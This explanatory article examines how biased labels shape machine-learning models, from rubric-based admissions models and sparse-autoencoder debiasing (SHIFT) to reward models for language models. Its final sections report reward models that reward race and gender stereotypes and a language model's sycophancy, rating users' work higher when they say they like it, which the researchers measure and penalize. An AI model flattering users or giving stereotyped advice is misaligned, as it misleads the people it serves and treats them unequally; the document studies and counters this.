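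If public service were the only concept, the ranking would not change. Suppose there is also a strong endorsement, which is truly worth half a point and which half of each gender has regardless of public service. The model still gives the endorsement the correct weight, but it ranks an applicant with only an endorsement above one with only public service, even though the applicant with public service is better. The table shows the results if the school admits 45 percent of applicants.

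| | True weights | Weights learned from biased scores |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of public service | 1 | 0.39 |
| Weight of a strong endorsement | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Women in the admitted class | 67% | 52% |
| Share of women admitted | 60% | 46% |
| Share of men admitted | 30% | 44% |
| Average quality of the class | 1.25 | 1.00 |

Audit bias is still zero. Men with public service and no strong endorsement also lose their places. The R² in this example is only 0.09, so the biased labels move the average predictions for men and women 0.18 points apart, but women lose almost a quarter of their places.

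A larger deduction can make the weight negative. If evaluators took five points from women, the weight of public service would be −0.52, and the model would penalize people for public service. A rule against negative weights, which a later section discusses for language models, would raise the weight to zero but not to one.

With many concepts, the ridge regression result described earlier implies that biased labels shift each concept's weight by the label gap times that concept's weight in a model predicting whether the applicant is a man. A concept more common among women can therefore keep its correct weight if other concepts already account for that difference.

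A developer can read the weights of a concept model, but can't judge them without knowing what they should have been. Isley and colleagues point out that there is no consensus on which factors admissions should reward. How much leadership experience should count, for example, depends on the program.

### A bias toward certain majors

Isley and colleagues tested a bias that acts directly on a concept. They raised the scores of applicants who had majored in economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men, and lowered everyone else's. At the highest setting, the favored majors gained an average of five points over the others. Ridge regression would normally have shrunk the weights on these majors, so they exempted those weights from the penalty in the models that included the majors.

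The rubric models' audit bias stayed near zero, and they admitted more women than the black-box models did. But the average original score of their admitted class fell as the bias grew, and eventually dropped below that of the black-box models' class. This is probably because the rubric records each applicant's major exactly, while an embedding model has to infer it from a summary of the transcript. The exemption from the penalty probably added to the effect, so this is a hard test for the rubric.

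Deleting the major from the rubric would help only partly, because grades in courses such as microeconomics, along with markers for missing values, would still reveal much about what a person studied. Many of these features also measure preparation that a policy program has good reason to want.

### Evaluators who change the criteria

People can distort the weights they give to applicants' strengths without misjudging the strengths themselves. In *Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005), participants judged male and female applicants for jobs such as police chief, and decided that the job required whichever credentials the man had. The discrimination disappeared when participants committed to the hiring criteria before learning the applicants' gender.

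A rubric fixes the list of criteria in advance, but a model that learns how to weight them from evaluators' overall scores can still copy the evaluators' weighting. If they valued education mainly in men, a model without gender as an input would apply a blend of their standards for men and women to everyone.

Clear criteria may do more good earlier, when people create the labels. *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* (Quinn, 2021) describes an experiment in which teachers graded identical writing that they believed came from either a Black or a White child. Teachers were 4.7 percentage points more likely to rate the writing at or above grade level when they believed the child was White (The Hechinger Report). When they used a rubric about how well the child recounted an event, the disparity disappeared, and about 37 percent said the writing met the standard (Education Week, 2020).

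With the rubric, teachers also answered a narrower question than whether the writing was at grade level, so the experiment doesn't show whether the clearer standard or the narrower question made the difference. Quinn found no connection between teachers' measured racial attitudes and the gap in their grades, so a school could not rely on a test of those attitudes to find the evaluators whose scores it should discard.

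A school could have evaluators agree on the weight of each criterion before seeing any applicants, then score applicants on each criterion separately. Weights chosen this way can't carry over either the bias or any good judgment in past scores. Experts may find it hard to state weights for hundreds of criteria.

### Signs that experts overlook

The criteria themselves can put a group at a disadvantage if experts have missed something. One example comes from the knee x-rays on which Koh and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models. Black patients in that collection reported pain scores 10.6 points higher than other patients did, on a 100-point scale. Radiologists grade the severity of knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on a standard scale that doctors developed decades ago in White British populations. Among patients with the same grade, the gap in pain was still 9.7 points, which seemed to suggest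 that most of it came from causes outside the knee, such as stress.

Researchers then trained a neural network to predict patients' own pain reports from the x-rays. Among patients with the same predicted pain, a gap of 6.1 points remained, so the predictions accounted for 43 percent of the original gap, compared with 9 percent for the radiologists' grade.

Even among patients of the same race, the network's predictions tracked pain better than the grade did, so the network was not simply recognizing race. The grade and 18 other features that radiologists record explained only 73 percent of the variation in its predictions, and adjusting for them left the link between those predictions and pain almost unchanged. The network was therefore using information that a concept model built from the recorded features would have missed.

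The omission could affect treatment. The researchers simulated a rule under which patients are considered for knee replacement if they have severe pain and severe arthritis. Replacing the radiologists' grade with the network's measure raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11 to 22 percent. However, neither measure predicted pain well, with the network explaining 16 percent of the variation and the grade 10 percent. The researchers also could not tell which features of the knee the network was using, so they had no new concept to add to the list.

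Letting the network use the whole image helped largely because patients had reported their own pain. Observers judge pain differently depending on a patient's race. If the labels had been doctors' estimates of pain, using the whole image could have let the network learn the doctors' bias. The makeup of the training data also mattered. The full network reduced the unexplained racial gap by 4.7 times as much as the grade did, but a network trained without Black patients reduced it by only 2.3 times as much.

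### Does simplicity create inequity?

In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) make a more general argument against leaving features out. In their model, an applicant's quality depends only on features, not on group membership, but the disadvantaged group's share of applicants falls steadily as quality rises. A simple rule uses only some of the features and gives everyone who matches on them the same score, their average quality.

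Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of a college that stops reading essays. Suppose all applicants have the same grades, an excellent essay is worth one point, and half of the advantaged group and a fifth of the disadvantaged group write one. If the groups are the same size, the college gives everyone the average score of 0.35. If it instead first admitted the disadvantaged applicants with excellent essays, who make up 10 percent of the pool, and then treated everyone else as before, the class would be both better and more diverse at some admission rates, and no worse on either measure at any rate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simple rule has an alternative with these properties.

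The second theorem shows that ignoring the essays gives the college a reason to use group membership. Knowing an applicant's group doesn't improve its predictions of quality if it reads the essays, but if it ignores them, it can predict better by giving advantaged applicants 0.5 and disadvantaged applicants 0.2.

This incentive can be strong when a rule uses very few features. In another of their examples, applicants are qualified if they have at least two of three strengths. Suppose each strength is present in 90 percent of the advantaged group and 10 percent of the disadvantaged group. If a school admits half the applicants and can check only one strength, 91 percent of its class is qualified. If it instead checks only group membership and admits the advantaged group, 97 percent of its class is qualified. Group membership is therefore the most useful single fact to check, even though it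 has no direct effect on anyone's qualifications.

The argument has much less force against a rubric with hundreds of items, for several reasons:

- A rule counts as simple in this sense only if it pools applicants of different quality. Any real rubric probably does so to some extent, but applicants with the same scores on hundreds of relevant items should differ much less than applicants who match on a few. If the concepts capture everything relevant, the theorems don't apply.
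- Ridge regression scores applicants with a weighted sum, which can give nearly everyone a different score. Kleinberg and Mullainathan say that such linear models fall outside their definition and leave them as an open question.
- The theorems assume that the decision-maker knows applicants' true quality. When labels are biased, extra features can also help a model predict the evaluators' errors.

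The first theorem also does not imply that using more features is always fairer. If the college reads every essay and admits the top 35 percent, it admits all the excellent writers, and only 29 percent of the class comes from the disadvantaged group. Without essays, it would choose at random, and that share would be 50 percent. The alternative that improved both measures treated equally good essays differently depending on the writer's group, which a group-blind rubric cannot do.

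The second theorem is a warning about incomplete rubrics. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment in which racial disparities in callbacks grew after laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records. One interpretation is that employers used race to guess at the records they could no longer ask about. An employer still sees the applicant's name, though, while a model limited to concept scores can make such guesses only from whatever group information those scores contain.

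### A second channel for what the concepts miss

A developer who suspects that the concepts are incomplete can let the model use some of the remaining information. In *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, Wang, Jabbour and colleagues (2022) propose two ways to do this. Their motivation came from a neural network that had learned that an abnormally narrow windpipe helps identify a chronic lung disease. Most doctors would leave this sign off a list of relevant features.

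The first method trains a model on the concepts, then trains a second model, called a residual channel, on the whole input to predict the first model's errors. The final prediction is the sum of the two models' outputs. The other method trains one model on the concepts and the whole input together, but penalizes weights on anything other than the concepts more heavily than weights on the concepts. The developer chooses the strongest penalty that doesn't noticeably reduce accuracy on data like the training set.

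Both methods are meant to avoid shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. To test the methods, the researchers added visual noise to bird photographs in amounts that depended on the bird's attributes. A model could then use the noise to predict the species.

| Model | Accuracy with the shortcut | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image only | 75.7% | 55.8% |
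| Concepts only | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Concepts and image, no extra penalty | 76.0% | 69.7% |
| Concepts, then residual channel | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| Concepts and image, extra penalty | 76.0% | 75.2% |

These are good results, but they depend on the assumption that the shortcut doesn't help predict the label once the model has the concepts. Biased labels violate this assumption. When evaluators mark women down, gender still helps predict the recorded scores of applicants whose concepts are identical.

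A residual channel trained on biased labels can bring back all the bias that the concepts kept out. Let C be the concept scores, X the whole application and Y′ the recorded score. With unlimited data, the first model predicts E[Y′ | C], the average recorded score of applicants with the same concept scores. The second model predicts the average remaining error given the whole application, which is E[Y′ | X] − E[Y′ | C]. The sum is E[Y′ | X], which is what a model trained without concepts would predict. The kitchen-sink model also estimates E[Y′ | X], and it learned the added bias in the admissions experiment.

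The extra penalty offers only limited protection. A model that ignores gender predicts the biased scores less accurately, so a developer who refuses to give up accuracy on those scores will choose a penalty weak enough for the model to keep using gender. The developer would need some true labels to judge how much stronger the penalty should be.

Wang, Jabbour and colleagues also tried a shortcut based on patients' sex. They selected chest x-rays so that being male was strongly correlated with having fluid in the lungs, and varied this correlation in the test data. The version with the extra penalty was consistently better than the alternatives, but every method did much worse when the correlation was reversed. The researchers changed which patients were in the data rather than their diagnoses, so this was not a test of label bias. Their "concepts" were 2,048 unnamed numbers from a network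 trained to detect enlarged hearts.

A residual channel may be more useful as a diagnostic tool. Experts could examine the applications whose predictions it changes most and look for qualifications that the rubric missed. They could then add those qualifications as named concepts and discard the channel. As with the original rubric, they would have to avoid criteria that merely explain the evaluators' bias.

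### Using group membership deliberately

A group-blind rubric also rules out uses of group membership that many people consider legitimate. Isley and colleagues give medical risk and affirmative action as examples.

In medicine, people with the same measured features can face different risks because of biological differences or living conditions that the features don't capture. Suppose everyone in two equally large groups has the same age and weight, but 2 percent of one group and 4 percent of the other have a disease. A clinic screens anyone whose risk exceeds 3.5 percent. A model that doesn't use group membership estimates everyone's risk at 3 percent, so the clinic screens nobody, including the group whose risk is 4 percent.

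Adding group membership helps here because the difference between the groups is real. If the recorded diagnoses differed only because one group saw doctors less often, adding group membership would teach the model that this group needed less screening. The synthetic health data described earlier showed a similar effect when a model of medical costs included race.

Affirmative action raises a question of values rather than accuracy. Even with perfect labels, an institution may want to consider group membership to address past injustice, and a model limited to group-neutral concepts can't do that. Concepts can still account for some kinds of disadvantage. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that selection processes often consider where applicants live and what educational opportunities they had, and a rubric could include either.

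### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. Isley and colleagues say that rubric features protect strongly against disparate treatment, which audit experiments are designed to detect, but less well against disparate impact. Distorted weights are an example of disparate impact.

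Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers both kinds in employment. If a practice has a disparate impact, the employer must show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A worker can still win by identifying an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. A rubric of job-related criteria could help an employer defend its choice of features, but it wouldn't by itself justify the weights a model learned from biased scores.

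Federal enforcement has weakened. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and in December 2025 the Department of Justice removed disparate-impact rules from its regulations on race discrimination by recipients of federal funds, which include most universities. Workers can still sue employers under Title VII, which an executive order can't repeal. Deliberate use of race has also become harder to defend. In 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programs at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

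Some remedies for label bias, such as orthogonalization, may create legal risks. Correcting women's scores before training may pose similar risks, because the developer uses each applicant's gender even if the finished model does not.

A disparate-impact claim usually starts with a comparison of selection rates, but that comparison can fail to reveal distorted weights. In the public service example, the biased model admits 46 percent of women and 44 percent of men, so it appears to favor women slightly. With the correct weights, the school would have admitted 60 percent of women and 30 percent of men.

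## Tests with features discovered inside neural networks

Writing a rubric takes a lot of expert time, and experts can overlook signs that matter. An institution could avoid much of this work by extracting features from a neural network's internal activity and naming them afterwards. Existing tests don't show whether such features protect against biased labels. The best-known experiment removed gender features from a classifier whose labels were correct, and the largest study flipped labels at random rather than in a biased way.

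### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool for finding such features is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of thousands. It approximates an activation x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε,

where each v is a fixed direction that represents one feature, each f is how strongly that feature is active, b is a constant, and ε is whatever the features fail to capture. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero.

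In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders of this kind on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as there were numbers in the activation it was trained on. To name a feature, a person reads the texts that activate it most. Raters scored interpretability on a scale from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6, randomly chosen features averaged 52.8, and the features that mattered most in the experiment described next averaged 81.5. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might have found the features harder to interpret.

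Nobody decides in advance what the features will measure. Some will represent gender, because information about gender helps reconstruct the activations, and someone has to find and remove those features.

### The SHIFT experiment

Marks and colleagues propose a method for this called SHIFT. They tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies that records each person's profession and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every label right by learning profession, gender or a mixture of the two. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. SHIFT has four steps:

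1. Train a linear classifier on the language model's activations, averaged over the words of each biography.
2. Estimate how setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's loss, and list the features with large effects.
3. Inspect each listed feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
4. Set the irrelevant features to zero and, optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same biographies.

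The list had 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. One of the features they removed responded to female-related words in women's biographies and made the language model more likely to predict words like "husband" and "née". One of the features they kept responded to nursing terms such as "RN".

The table shows accuracy on the test set. The gender column shows the share of biographies in which the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender would score about 50 percent. The last three methods used the balanced data, in which correct labels distinguish profession from gender.

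| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Twenty keywords chosen by the researchers | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
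| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The first two columns imply that the original classifier correctly classified about 99 percent of male professors and female nurses but only about 24 percent of female professors and male nurses. After SHIFT and retraining, these figures were about 95 and 91 percent. SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any labels that distinguished profession from gender. In a later version of the experiment, removing the same number of random features left accuracy on profession at 61.8 percent.

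### Why retraining was safe

The labels in this experiment were correct, which matters most in the last step, retraining. Once the classifier can recognize professors and nurses, gender doesn't help it predict the training labels, so retraining does little to make it use any remaining traces of gender.

If the labels were biased, gender would still help predict them, so a retrained classifier could recover gender from the remaining features, as the image classifiers did after researchers deleted gendered concepts. It could also use ε, which SHIFT leaves in place and which accounts for 1 to 15 percent of the variation in Pythia's activations.

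Skipping the retraining would avoid this problem, but doing so can have serious drawbacks. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the test with two larger models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They also tried to find the features with less computing, by fitting a sparse linear model that predicts profession from the autoencoder's features and having people inspect the features with the largest weights. For Gemma-2-9B, this took 107 seconds of computing instead of 908, not counting inspection time.

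| Method | Profession, 2B | Worst group, 2B | Profession, 9B | Worst group, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 69.6% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 23.4% |
| Keyword concepts | 90.1% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| SHIFT | 72.8% | 43.7% | 77.1% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 90.3% |
| Cheaper search with retraining | 95.1% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 91.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.1% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 90.5% |

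Without retraining, SHIFT improved accuracy on profession by only 3 to 6 percentage points. Most of the benefit in these models came from retraining, which biased labels would make risky.

The keyword results are the closest thing here to a comparison with expert criteria. In the original experiment, Marks and colleagues chose 20 words, such as "triage", "hospital", "tenure" and "dissertation", and scored each biography by how similar its representation was to each word's. The classifier used only those 20 scores. This method did worse than SHIFT on the tiny Pythia model, but on Gemma-2-9B it came within about 1 percentage point of SHIFT with retraining, without anyone having to inspect features. However, selecting students is much harder than telling professors from nurses, which is an easy task for a short list of words.

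### Deleting words works as well

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that the biographies are too simple a test. Its author deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the training texts and trained a classifier on an early layer of Pythia. The classifier identified the correct profession 93.7 percent of the time overall and 89.2 percent in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. Accuracy was only 86.5 percent with the later layer used in the original experiment.

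SHIFT also seems to have worked largely by removing words. Ten of the 55 features came from the embedding layer, where the model has looked up each word but not yet processed its context. Removing just those ten gave 85.6 percent accuracy, compared with 88.5 percent for removing all 55.

Deleting words is a form of redaction, and redaction left clear traces of gender in the admissions data. The results on biographies don't show whether SHIFT would do better on such documents. One advantage of SHIFT over a word list is that it can reveal an unwanted signal nobody thought to look for.

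### Noisy labels in 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether autoencoder features make better classifiers when training examples are few, classes are unbalanced, labels are incorrect, or test texts differ from the training texts. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines or spam, and trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma-2-9B.

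For each task, the researchers selected the autoencoder features whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, usually 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these classifiers with five standard methods applied to the ordinary activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. In most conditions, they used validation data to choose the best method for each task, then checked whether adding the autoencoder classifiers to the options improved the test results.

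That procedure doesn't work when the validation labels are also wrong. For label noise, the researchers therefore compared a single classifier using 128 autoencoder features with logistic regression on the activations. They randomly flipped between 0 and 50 percent of the training labels, in 11 steps, and tested on correct labels. The autoencoder features did not meaningfully improve average performance at any noise level. They also gave no consistent advantage in the other three conditions. The researchers found the same with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B for few examples, unbalanced classes and noisy labels.

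One more favorable result came from CoLA, a dataset of sentences that linguists labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A vote among three language models disagreed with the recorded label for 25 percent of 1,000 sentences. On those sentences, a classifier using a single feature that responds to ungrammatical text agreed with the vote more often than the 128-feature classifier, which agreed considerably more often than logistic regression on the activations. Restricting the features is meant to have this effect, since a classifier with only one feature has little capacity to learn the labelers' mistakes.

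But all three classifiers were about equally accurate over the whole test set, so the single feature must have done worse on the correctly labeled sentences. Also, the researchers noticed this feature because it disagreed with labels that looked wrong. Ordinary logistic regression could find many of the same mistakes.

### Random and group-dependent noise test different things

Random label noise mainly tests whether a classifier fits chance patterns in a limited sample, while group-dependent noise tests whether the classifier's features let it learn a pattern in the errors.

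If a training set of biographies had equal numbers of all four groups and 30 percent of the labels were flipped at random, professors of either gender would still be labeled "professor" 70 percent of the time, and gender features would make no difference to a classifier that recognizes professions.

If 60 percent of the female professors' labels are changed to "nurse" and all other labels are left unchanged, a classifier that recognizes both gender and profession will classify all the female professors as nurses, because only 40 percent of them still have the correct label. A classifier that recognizes only profession will classify everyone correctly, because 70 percent of all professors are still labeled "professor". In this ideal case, removing the gender features would raise accuracy on female professors from 0 to 100 percent, but it would not help under random noise.

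Autoencoder features didn't help with random noise, but that is therefore only weak evidence about whether they would help with biased labels. Kantamneni and colleagues' way of selecting features would also be a poor defense against biased labels. In the example, women make up 29 percent of the people labeled "professor" and 62 percent of those labeled "nurse". A feature that identifies women would differ strongly between the two labels, so the procedure might well select it.

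A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that trained classifiers on autoencoder features with group-dependent label noise, though it was not exhaustive. The follow-ups address neighboring problems:

- *SAEBench* (2025) turns SHIFT into an automatic score for autoencoders, using biographies and product reviews.
- Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, replace random words during training, which improves classification and makes the features more reliable on unfamiliar text.
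- Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, use autoencoders to reduce bias in models that combine images and text.
- *GFLC* (2025) does address label errors that depend on the group, but by correcting the labels rather than restricting the features.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run because Bias in Bios records both profession and gender. Researchers could change the labels of one group, as in the example, and compare classifiers with and without the gender features, before and after retraining.

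### Interpretability or the choice of features

In these experiments, the benefit came mainly from choosing which features to keep. Kantamneni and colleagues' classifiers used features that people can often name, but the unsuitable ones were not removed in the main tests, and the features gave no general advantage. Removing random features did not improve the biography classifier. Deleting a few kinds of words worked about as well as SHIFT and did not require interpreting the model's activations.

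Interpretability still matters because it lets people choose which features to remove. Marks and colleagues tried SHIFT on neurons but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of them. Even when they used balanced data to select the neurons, accuracy on profession reached only 75.5 percent. The features must also separate gender from profession well enough that removing gender leaves profession intact.

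A person does not always have to choose which features to remove. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) selects them with a second classifier trained to predict the unwanted signal, though someone must still decide that the signal is unwanted and supply labels for it. In the original experiment, removing the features people chose gave the same overall accuracy as removing those chosen using balanced data, and higher accuracy in the worst-performing group.

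People can also choose badly if a feature's name is wrong. In the sparse-probing study, a feature described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations of the same texts, because it responded mainly to the English phrase. Another feature identified places in Italy almost perfectly, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A discovered feature's description is only a guess based on examples, whereas a school using a rubric can compare each score with a definition written beforehand.

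SHIFT removes the features that people recognize as irrelevant and leaves the rest available, including thousands that nobody has inspected, while a rubric uses only the features that experts deliberately included. SHIFT's approach may be good enough when the labels are correct. But retraining on biased labels rewards the classifier for finding any trace of the group that people missed, so a rubric should be safer in that case.

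## Biased preference labels in language-model training

Developers also train chatbots and other language models on human judgments, usually labels that record which of two answers to a request is better. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard method. Developers first train a reward model to predict these labels, then adjust the language model so that its answers receive higher rewards.

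The reward model gives each answer y to a request x a single number, r(x, y), and predicts

chance that y₁ is preferred to y₂ = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))).

An answer whose reward is one point higher should therefore win 73 percent of the time.

A preference label records which answer a labeler preferred, but not why. If labelers tend to favor answers that steer women toward nursing and men toward construction, the reward model can learn to reward such answers, and the language model can learn to give them. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) notes that little is known about who labels most preference datasets.

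### Bias in existing reward models

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested Skywork, a widely used reward model, with pairs of requests that differed only in a person's race or gender, neither of which should have affected the answer. Skywork gave the same answer a higher reward under the "white" version of the request in 69 percent of comparisons, and under the "male" version in 74 percent. The average difference was about 0.24 points in both cases.

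Most of that difference is harmless in the training method the researchers used. The method compares each answer only with other answers to the same request, so a bonus they all receive cancels out. But Skywork also gave answers a bonus of about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender when they were paired with the version of the request they were written for. That bonus rewards a language model for answering the two versions differently. When the researchers trained a small model on these rewards, its answers became more helpful overall but also more dependent on race and gender.

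Other studies have found bias in reward models. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) put statements such as "I am a woman" before otherwise identical answers, which changed the models' preferences. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. These results don't show that the preference labels caused the bias, because developers usually build reward models from language models, which may already have been biased.

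### A reward based on a constitution

In September 2026, Gaebler, Isley, Lamparth, Casper and Goel tested whether concept features can keep biased preference labels from affecting a language model. Three of them had also run the admissions study, so the test is not independent confirmation. They started from Claude's constitution, a document that describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave.

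1. Claude Opus 4.7 turned the constitution into rubric items, each with a definition, a scoring scale and grading notes. After several rounds of revision there were 329.
2. The researchers kept the 89 items whose scores varied enough to be informative, or which they needed for their experiments.
3. They used three base models: Google's Gemma 3 12B, Alibaba's Qwen3 14B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Each scored a pool of candidate answers on the 89 items.
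4. Each model also read the full constitution and ranked the candidates by repeatedly picking the best one left.
5. The researchers fitted a reward to these rankings. It is a weighted sum of the 89 scores, and the chance of picking an answer is proportional to the exponential of its reward.
6. For a separate set of requests, the reward selected the best candidate answer to each, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the selected answers.

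The preference labels therefore came from language models rather than people. With only two candidates, the formula in step 5 is the same as for ordinary reward models. But an ordinary reward model, which the researchers call "neural", takes the whole request and answer as input, while the rubric reward takes only the 89 scores.

### Job recommendations with biased labels

In the gender experiment, the model read a description of a person and recommended one of two jobs. Women held at least 90 percent of the positions in one occupation and at most 10 percent in the other. Each description appeared once with a female name, such as Jennifer, and once with a male name, such as Michael, with matching pronouns. The experiment measured the share of recommendations that followed the stereotype. A model that ignores the name and pronouns scores 50 percent, because it recommends the same job in both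 versions.

The researchers then biased the labels. When a label favored the job that went against the stereotype, they flipped it with probability q, which they varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Before flipping, 52 to 58 percent of the labels favored the stereotypical job, depending on the base model. An initial share of 55 percent would rise to 73 percent at q = 0.4 and to 100 percent at q = 1.

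The researchers trained five neural reward models on these labels, ranging from a small model called DeBERTa to one with 27 billion parameters. They also refitted the rubric reward at each value of q. They then used each reward to choose answers for 1,000 new descriptions, each with a female and a male name, and fine-tuned a separate language model on each set of choices. They tested the fine-tuned models on about 200 further descriptions.

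As q increased, the share of stereotypical recommendations from GPT-OSS rose substantially with neural rewards but changed little with rubric rewards. Gemma and Qwen showed similar patterns. Scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction following did not consistently fall as q increased, so the biased training did not simply damage the models.

The bias also spread to a task outside the training. The researchers paired films that women had rated more highly than men with films that men had rated more highly, and asked the models which one to suggest to a named friend. Models trained with neural rewards increasingly matched the film to the friend's gender as q rose, although the biased labels concerned only jobs. Models trained with rubric rewards again changed little. Some matching could be a reasonable guess, since men and women rated these films differently, but that would not explain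 why it increased with q.

### Why the rubric blocks the stereotype

Both answers in a pair concern the same person, so an item score that depends only on that person's gender is the same for both and cancels out of the comparison. The reward can favor stereotypes only if it includes an item whose score depends on the combination of gender and job.

One item measures whether the model treats comparable people differently. The grader removes the name and pronouns from the request, gets a new answer from the model, and rates how much the original answer differs from the new one, from 0 to 4. The rating does not indicate which group benefits.

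Suppose the model recommends becoming an electrician when the prompt doesn't give the person's gender. A response that recommends becoming a dental hygienist instead scores 3 on the item, whether the person is Jennifer or Michael, and one that recommends becoming an electrician scores 0. Fully biased labels favor the hygienist response for Jennifer and the electrician response for Michael. A positive weight on the item would fit Jennifer's label but contradict Michael's, and a negative weight would do the reverse, so a weight of zero fits the two labels best.

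Biased labels can still do harm in this example. Labels that favored the electrician job for both people would give the item a negative weight, which penalizes unequal treatment. The biased labels remove that penalty, although they can't turn it into a reward for stereotypes.

Scores on other items might also reflect the stereotype. One of the 89 items concerns care grounded in the user's situation. The graders saw the names and, like any automated scorer, could be biased. If they rated stereotypical recommendations as better suited to the person, a positive weight on that item would reward the stereotype.

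The comparison with neural rewards was also uneven because the models trained on different data. The neural models trained on 400 job comparisons, all subject to flipping. The rubric reward used only 200 of these, along with 600 unaltered rankings from experiments on other topics. Most of those rankings had four to nine candidates, so they contained many more choices than the job comparisons. By a rough count, job comparisons made up 200 of the 3,200 choices used to train the rubric reward, or about 6 percent. The unaltered rankings may have helped keep its weights stable. Training the neural models on the same mixture would show how much of the difference comes from the rubric itself.

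### An unwanted weight in plain view

In the sycophancy experiment, the researchers studied a bias they had not added, the model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The model rated each poem, mathematical solution or argument from 1 to 5, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. The researchers measured sycophancy as the average difference between the two ratings, which should be zero.

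The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, and Gemma was given the constitution when it ranked the answers. The reward fitted to Gemma's rankings still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. The bias toward sycophancy in Gemma's rankings is also label bias, although it doesn't favor a demographic group.

With a neural reward model, the researchers would have had to discover this preference through testing. In the rubric reward they could read it off the weights and change it. They subtracted a penalty from each answer's reward:

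β × standard deviation of the reward × (sycophancy score + performative independence score).

Performative independence means shifting away from the user's opinion to appear independent. Penalizing it along with sycophancy keeps the model from learning to contradict users instead of flattering them. With β = 0.5, an answer that scores two levels higher on sycophancy than another loses a lead of one standard deviation over it.

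Stronger penalties substantially reduced the rating difference in all three models. They also worked on arguments, although training had used only poems and mathematical solutions. At the higher settings, the difference was smaller than in the other open and commercial models the researchers tested, but it did not disappear. One reason is that scoring errors can make a sycophantic answer look less sycophantic than a better one, and a larger penalty does not correct this. The researchers suggest averaging several gradings of each answer.

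This approach requires an item that measures the intended trait. The first version of the sycophancy item tested for features such as praise, which a good poem may deserve. The revised item compares the answer with a new answer to a request that doesn't reveal the user's opinion.

### Sign constraints

The researchers also fitted a version of the reward with sign constraints, which prevented negative weights on items for desirable behavior and positive weights on items for undesirable behavior. They set no constraint on the two items that measure how fully an answer develops left-leaning and right-leaning arguments, because the constitution gives no reason to favor either side.

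For Gemma, the constraint rules out a reward for sycophancy but doesn't guarantee a penalty, because it allows a weight of zero. It also can't correct a positive weight that is too small, as in the public service example.

In the gender experiment, the rubric reward was about equally stable with and without the sign constraints, so the limited information in the rubric seems to have blocked the bias, rather than the constraints. Constraints are probably most useful as a precaution when nobody has time to inspect dozens of weights, provided someone can say in advance which behaviors are desirable.

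### How far the results extend

The gender bias was artificial, as in the admissions study, and took a simple form. Real labelers might also prefer a more encouraging tone toward men or more cautious advice for women, and some rubric items could pick up such differences. The researchers trained each model only once per setting, so their margins of error don't include variation between training runs.

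The rubric also covers only the behaviors that the constitution led Claude to list. Training could push a model toward a behavior the rubric doesn't measure if that behavior tends to accompany high scores. For example, a rubric that rewards thoroughness but has no item for brevity encourages long answers.

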